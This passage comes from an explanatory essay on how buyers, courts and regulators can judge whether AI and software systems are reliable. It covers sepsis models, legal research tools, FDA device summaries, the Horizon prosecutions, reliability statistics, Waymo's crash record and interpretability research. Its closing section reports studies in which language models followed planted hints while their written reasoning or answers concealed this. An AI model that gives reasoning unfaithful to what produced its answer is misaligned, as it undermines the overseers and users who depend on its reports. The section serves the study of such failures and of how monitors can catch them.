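| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version's AUC matched or exceeded Epic's range at three of the four sites and fell just below it at Michigan, so on this measure the gap has largely closed. But about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The percentages in the last row assume that each hospital sets its threshold so that the model flags 60% of sepsis cases, which required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases without any sign that something was wrong.

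The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model's detection rate falls to 42%. That may be too harsh, since an early warning is less useful for patients who are already clearly ill when they arrive.

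In another respect, the results may be too favourable. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order both. An alert could therefore be counted as correct because of the orders it had prompted. Rates of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

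Better evidence was slow to reach some hospitals. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. The researchers had received Epic's figures for the new version in a video call. A hospital without such contacts would have found it hard to compare those figures with its own results.

### Free of hallucination

A seller's claim can also be narrower than it sounds. After lawyers began filing briefs that cited invented cases, legal publishers offered AI research tools that retrieve real documents before a language model writes an answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations.

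Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), most of them at Stanford University, tested these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. They wrote 202 legal questions, registered their plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. Some questions contained a false premise, and others concerned law that had recently changed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

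LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so in about 33%. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, did so in 43%. Retrieval therefore helped, but the tools were far less reliable than advertised. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, but when asked why she had dissented, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added further errors.

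LexisNexis promised only that the linked citations were real. A tool can meet that standard while citing a real case that has been overruled or does not support the answer.

The rates do not apply directly to everyday legal work, because the researchers chose some questions to be difficult and the companies have changed their products since 2024. But a lawyer could not have estimated the everyday rate from the advertising either, because the companies had released no comparable test results and did not open their tools to inspection.

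### What device summaries leave out

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical AI device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence, which buyers can read. Eric Wu and colleagues read the summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020 (*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, 2021). The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which run a device on data that hospitals have already collected and so cannot show how doctors respond to its output. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site, and 59 did not give the number of patients. Only 17 mentioned results for demographic subgroups.

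*A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found similar omissions in a larger sample of 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the devices' FDA summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and about 18% reported their age.

Companies give the FDA confidential material that the public summary may omit, so a missing figure does not prove that the manufacturer skipped the test. The FDA may therefore have good reason to authorise a device that looks poorly tested in the summary. But a hospital has only the summary. If it treats many elderly patients and the summary gives no ages, it cannot tell whether the reported accuracy applies to them without testing the device itself.

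### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office asserted that Horizon, the accounting software behind the wrongful prosecutions of people who ran its branches, was "robust", and the law made that assertion very hard to challenge. Nobody published a misleading accuracy score for the system.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use computer evidence in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal. Its prosecutions using Horizon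 began in the year the rule changed.

Solicitors Journal also reports Paul Marshall's argument that the change was a "colossal" error based on two false beliefs, that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. If both were true, the presumption would be reasonable, because a person accused on the basis of a faulty record could usually point to the fault, but when a failure is silent, the accused sees only a wrong number.

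Branch operators could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but the Post Office held that evidence. It knew of bugs that operators could not have seen and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting, who therefore had no means of proving that the computer was wrong. Each successful prosecution could also seem to confirm that Horizon was reliable, although the court had presumed this without testing it.

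The convictions continued until 2015. In 2019, a group of operators established in a civil case that Horizon had been unreliable. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them. Courts overturned some convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest.

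The presumption still applies. In January 2025 the government asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which covers England and Wales. In September 2026 the government still listed this as a closed call for evidence, which suggests it had not yet published a decision.

Some form of the presumption that computers work correctly may be worth keeping for practical reasons. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* warns that trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, and fraud cases can involve thousands of digital documents. It suggests that the law might treat text messages differently from evidence generated by software. The ministry also attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which a new rule could not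 entirely prevent. But if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would at least have had to produce some evidence of this before each conviction.

AI makes the presumption harder to defend. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the call, argue that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date, because the police now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-recognition program that picks out the wrong person may be working as intended, since its developers expected some false matches. A court that correctly presumed the program was working would still need to know how often its matches are wrong.

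## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

A hospital that wanted better evidence than a seller's figures could test a system on many cases with known answers and count the failures. Even if there were none, the system's true failure rate could be above zero, and the number of cases tested determines how high it could be.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one case. If the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time at that rate. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of:

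(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, though the true rate may be far lower.

The rule also gives the number of cases needed to test a system against a target. To show that the scan program stays below the earlier limit of one missed tumour in 2,500 cleared scans, the hospital would have to follow up 7,500 cleared patients and find no missed tumours. If it found one, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the hospital would need about 11,900 patients.

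### When only some failures are noticed

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only a share *d* of them, a record with no noticed failures bounds the rate of noticed failures, *d* × *p*. The bound on the true failure rate *p* is therefore 3/(*dn*).

| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound after 30,000 cases with no known failure | Quiet cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 2,500 |
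|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 200 | 375,000 |

The last row matches the hospital's scan program, since each missed tumour had a 2% chance of being traced back to it. Properly following up 7,500 patients would therefore provide as much evidence as waiting for complaints in 375,000 cases.

In practice, *d* is usually unknown, and it can't be estimated from a record with no reported failures. If *d* might be zero, no number of cases without a reported failure puts a limit on the failure rate. A seller who cites millions of uses without a reported problem has given *n*, but limiting the failure rate also requires *d*.

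### One failure in a billion hours

Testing cannot show that a system meets some reliability targets, even if every failure is obvious. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known of these targets, which allows a civil airliner fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

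By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running day and night.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined several ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was to fix each bug as it appears and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. They applied this method to data from an experimental program, with a target of a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and finding the last of these would have taken more than 300,000 years.

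Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In one military command system, the predicted time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units, but total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. A fix can also introduce a new bug that is worse than the old one.

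Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions should fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But if they share a weakness that makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

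Butler and Finelli accept one theoretical exception. If a system acts only once a day and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could be enough. The exception does not cover flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

A system with such a low failure rate may be possible, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who built one would not know they had until it had been in use for a very long time.

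### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars face a milder version of the same problem because road deaths are rare per mile. In the United States, human drivers have caused roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the lower rate, a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

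Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would cause about 62 deaths over 7 billion miles, compared with about 77 for human drivers. Even if the cars were no safer, chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. So 7 billion miles would be barely enough, and a few more deaths than expected would make the result inconclusive.

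In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock therefore argued that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

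Testing can expose a dangerous system much faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It had only six of the 14 driving skills they tested for, and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A system that crashes that often has a 95% chance of crashing at least once in 1,000 miles.

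### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three depends on three assumptions, and AI systems often break all of them.

The cases have to be independent. If the hospital's 30,000 test images came from 3,000 patients, and the program was always right or wrong about all ten images of a patient, the test would have only 3,000 independent cases, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A driving system makes many decisions per second in almost the same situation, so counting its decisions can overstate the amount of testing even more. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts the statistics to tests in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails.

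Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers cannot test software in one environment and calculate how reliable it will be in another. Mechanical engineers can often test a part under a heavier load than it will ever carry, but software has no general equivalent of load. A self-driving car's clean record in Phoenix therefore gives no numerical bound on its failure rate in a city with snow.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that a reliability claim about a software version needs tests of that same version. Strictly, the test count restarts with every update, unless there is evidence that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

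Poor records can also make a test's results misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. If the log showed only "four failures", the number of missed dangers could be from zero to four, and the 95% upper bound on their rate from 3 to 9.2 in 50,000. The paper shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

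Some of the monitor's mistakes are also hard to identify. If it makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to simulate it.

### Adding what is known before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. Developers normally know more, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine earlier evidence with test results. Before the test, an assessor states a degree of belief, called a prior, and then updates it as the results come in. But an assessor who chooses a convenient prior can reach almost any conclusion.

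Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some goal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then uses whichever prior consistent with this belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car causes at most a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Call that goal *g* and the human rate *h*. In the worst case, the car has a 90% chance of only just meeting the goal and a 10% chance of being very slightly worse than people. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor can be at least this confident that the car is no worse than people:

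0.9e^(−*gn*) / (0.9e^(−*gn*) + 0.1e^(−*hn*))

With *h* at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 75 million miles, compared with 273 million under the rule of three. But if the assessor was only 50% sure at the start, reaching 95% takes about 300 million miles. The comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently, but starting with a weak prior clearly doesn't reduce the testing needed below what the rule of three requires.

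The result therefore depends on what justifies the 90%. One possible justification is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, someone with no other information should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. Ten successes would give 92%. But the new project has to resemble the old ones, and someone has to know that the old ones met their targets.

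Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that prior knowledge could help substantially if a car's design gives strong grounds to expect it to be safe. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind this approach writes more cautiously that strong claims remain hard to prove. Even with the same 90% belief, the aviation target would still require about 830 million hours of testing.

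### Simulation and proof

Simulation can reduce the miles a test needs by leaving out the uneventful ones. Suppose dangerous situations arise once every 10,000 miles and deaths can happen only in those situations. If a car gets through 30,000 simulated dangerous situations without a death, the bound on its death rate is 1 in 10,000 per situation, or one death per 100 million miles. A road test would need 300 million miles without a death to establish the same bound.

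This works only if the simulation is realistic and the list of dangers is complete. A danger nobody thought of adds nothing to the simulated death rate but can still kill people on the road. Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but a set of crashes caused by people cannot include mistakes that only a computer would make.

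A simulation also needs a test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result is right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but add that doubts about the oracle limit what anyone can conclude from them. If the oracle recognises only a tenth of the failures, *d* in the corrected formula is 0.1, and a million simulated runs provide only as much evidence as 100,000 runs with a perfect oracle.

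Formal proof avoids sampling. Engineers describe a program and a desired property mathematically, then prove that the program has the property for every permitted input. A NASA page argues that developers of life-critical systems must use such methods because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

Proofs are most useful for narrow properties, such as a controller never requesting more than a certain speed. They are much less useful for a claim like "the car recognises pedestrians", because nobody has a mathematical definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also point out that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. For example, a proof that a car can always stop in time may assume a dry road, in which case it doesn't apply on ice.

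### What Waymo's fleet has shown

A large enough fleet can collect the miles that a test programme can't, though it exposes the public to the risk in the meantime. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal to limit this risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding it only as safe miles accumulate.

Waymo has published the most detailed record. Its September figures (Waymo, 2026) cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance.

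Waymo bases the human rate on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on a chart, so the intervals here are calculated from the counts, treating the human rate as exact.

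| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

These reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Serious crashes are hard to miss, and operators have to report them to the federal regulator, so *d* should be close to 1 for Waymo's cars. For human drivers *d* is lower, because about 32% of their injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the human rate for any injury by 0.68, which is the same correction as in 3/(*dn*). Without it, the reduction in crashes with any injury would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the other two human rates, so its advantage there may be larger than the table suggests.

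The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Driverless operators report even tiny bumps, so its researchers first had to make the crash reports comparable. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* says that 22% of 736 reported crashes were of a kind that people would normally report to the police. On this basis, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

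Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, so even a record of no deaths would barely have been enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower. There has been at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was fatally struck by another vehicle, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one death, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national human rate, although the true rate could be much lower.

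Results for some smaller crash categories are also uncertain. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant. In Atlanta it reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

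Waymo's record also combines many software releases. The company argues, correctly, that separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles, so even a perfect record over that distance would not by itself show that a new release causes fewer serious injuries than people do. Confidence in the latest release therefore depends partly on evidence that it is no worse than earlier ones.

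These results do not apply to other companies' cars. IIHS notes that other operators publish few or no mileage figures and that no national rule requires them to. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### How safe is safe enough?

These calculations don't determine what failure rate to accept. One approach is to require the system to be at least as good as the people it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons often fail.

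The result depends on which people the system is compared with. Waymo's published human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. In some other research, the company uses a stricter standard, a driver who is sober and watching the hazard. The meaning of "at least as good" can also be unclear. If a new alarm misses fewer dangers than the old one but raises more false alarms, its effect on safety depends on how the staff respond.

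Regulators can instead set an absolute target, as they do in aviation. This avoids arguments about the right comparison, but the target may be impossible to verify. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while a proposed newer design had to be 100 times more reliable. They were discouraged that requirements had become stricter without similar progress in checking whether systems met them. They suggest that some systems could start with a less strict target, as long as people openly treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

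Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. An early British nuclear guideline did not let safety assessments assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would be enough to support that figure.

The required level can also depend on how much harm a failure would do. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether someone could still prevent the harm. Salako and Muhammad explain that the combined rating determines how rigorous development and checking must be. A silent failure should rate badly on the last factor, because a driver who gets no warning has less chance to react.

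The scan program's limit of one miss in 2,500 cleared scans also depends on how much harm a miss causes. If the cancer grew faster and a miss did ten times the harm, the limit would be one in 25,000, and the hospital would have to follow up 75,000 patients without finding a miss.

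## What kind of transparency helps people rely on a system correctly?

A hospital that cannot follow up 75,000 patients might ask the supplier to make the scan program transparent instead. The supplier could respond in four quite different ways:

| What the supplier opens up | What the hospital gets | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner workings | The program's code and learned settings | Engineers and auditors with time to study them, and ordinary users if the model is very simple |
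| Explanations of single outputs | A heat map on each scan, marking the areas that most affected the label | The radiologist, if the map reflects what the program computed |
| Documentation of data and tests | Miss rates by tumour size and type of scanner | Buyers and regulators, before anyone uses the program |
| Disclosure of failures | A list of known misses and faults | Hospitals that already use the program, injured patients and courts |

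At this hospital, no radiologist reads the cleared scans, so nobody would see their heat maps. The people the Post Office prosecuted over Horizon needed it to disclose the system's failures, since it already knew about some of the bugs. But most of the academic dispute is about whether people must be able to understand how a high-stakes system works.

### Models that people can follow

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that models used for high-stakes decisions must be interpretable. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An interpretable model has a form that its users can understand, such as a short list of rules.

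A common compromise is to keep the black box and add explanations, typically from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. The explanations must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which.

An explanation can also match the outputs but give the wrong reason for them. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that included race to imitate the program's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so the model could match the scores well even if COMPAS never used race directly.

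According to Rudin, three rules based only on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2% of forms with two entries. A score based on a typing error looks like any other score, but a defendant could check three rules by hand. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

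Secrecy can cause similar problems outside the courts. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Google replaced the official US air quality index with an outside company's secret model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables, such as ages and test results. For images, Rudin accepts that complex networks have brought large gains in accuracy, but thinks developers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Language models are harder, because nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a medical consultation. In 2018, Rudin reported never having found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, a claim that would be harder to make today.

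### Evidence instead of understanding

The opposing view starts from medicine, where doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory false. On this view, a hospital should choose whichever program does best in careful tests of the task it will perform, because a less accurate program harms patients even if everyone understands it.

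Both sides can cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But using the ratings to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. Supporters of interpretable models say that a doctor who saw the rule would have noticed the problem. Their opponents reply that nobody should use a model for a decision it hasn't been tested on. Both points are sound, but the model would have scored very well in a test on old records. A trial of the new use could have revealed the danger, though reading the rule would have been much cheaper and safer.

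Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, develop the case for evidence into a theory of justified belief. They call a computation opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most computations in science are opaque to everyone because they have too many steps. If people had to check every step, they could hardly ever believe a computer simulation. Under the theory, called computational reliabilism, they may believe the result if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability, all outside the computation: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

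*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, such as accuracy and error handling; the scientific knowledge built into the program; and debate, testing and replication by the wider community.

Durán uses a program by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang to illustrate why accuracy is not enough. They trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and its AUC was 0.95. But criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science links it to the distance between someone's eyes. Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing the program's classifications. Knowing which facial measurements it used would not change this.

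### Failures missing from the record

Silent failures are a serious problem for reliabilism because a program whose mistakes stay hidden will build up a good record. Durán writes that visibly successful practices tend to last and less successful ones tend to disappear, but a practice can also last if its failures are invisible.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the past performance of people working with AI as an indicator of reliability, but acknowledge that researchers can measure it only on cases with known correct answers.

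Reliabilists can reply that they always meant reliability to be more than a track record. Durán defines it as a propensity, meaning that the system would usually give true outputs over a suitable range of cases. Other indicators can therefore expose a bad system before its record does. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An inspector could have found all this without knowing of any injuries. Similarly, an inspector could object to the scan program because nobody follows up the patients it clears, even though its record is clean.

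This is a good reply to the claim that reliabilists must accept a clean record at face value, but it doesn't give the hospital a failure rate. Durán offers no fixed rule for weighing the indicators, and good engineering practice alone can't show that a program misses fewer than one tumour in 2,500 cleared scans. Engineers also learned which practices to value partly from how earlier systems performed, and they would not have seen those systems' silent failures. Evidence that someone has looked for failures with a method that can find them should therefore count for more than the other indicators.

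### Does seeing the model help people catch its mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

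The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, even when there were more bathrooms than bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

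In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment in the earlier experiments, so in the fourth they told some of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. This warning helped people correct the model, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among those who received it. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again.

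The participants were not property experts, and a price formula is much simpler than a scan program, so transparency may not distract radiologists in the same way. The warning's effect is encouraging for silent failures, because people did not need to understand the model to benefit from the warning. A detector of unusual inputs could issue such warnings automatically.

The researchers knew which apartments to use because they had found the flaw by reading the formula. Access to the model's inner workings therefore helped the people who studied it in advance, but not those who used it one case at a time.

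### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation of a single output might be easier to use than a formula. Earlier studies had found that such explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would probably have raised their scores.

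Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. For beer reviews, the results were:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
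| People who also saw the words that most influenced the AI | 88% |

Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the explanation, possibly because those mistakes were easy to see.

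Explanations written by an expert did no better. Bansal and colleagues also showed people the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its low-confidence advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. The participants who judged reviews also learned after each review whether they had been right, which should have taught them when to doubt the AI.

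Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on AI in health care, and her colleagues argue that current methods of explanation are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Heat maps, for example, show which parts of a picture mattered to a program but not how the program used them. In Rudin's example, a program's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. If the scan program missed a tumour because it gave no weight to that part of the image, the map would leave the tumour unmarked and draw the radiologist's attention elsewhere.

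The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of Ghassemi's talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead. An auditor who compared thousands of heat maps might notice, for example, that a program for finding collapsed lungs often relied on chest drains. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations for individual patients against such criticism.

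### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reasoning models seem to explain their answers in the intermediate steps they write, called a chain of thought. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, and researchers then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favors that answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

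Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites these figures and applies a similar test to 12 open models with 498 questions. These models acknowledged the hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Their training and model family predicted the rate better than their size did. The figures also depend on how researchers judge an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

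A user may also see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested, and searched both texts for words related to the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it. The 88% may be too high, because words such as "pattern" can appear without acknowledging that the hint mattered. Even so, a monitor that can read the reasoning would catch much that is missing from the answers.

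Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this on ordinary questions. For example, a model may argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that three leading commercial models systematically gave unfaithful reasoning on medical tasks.

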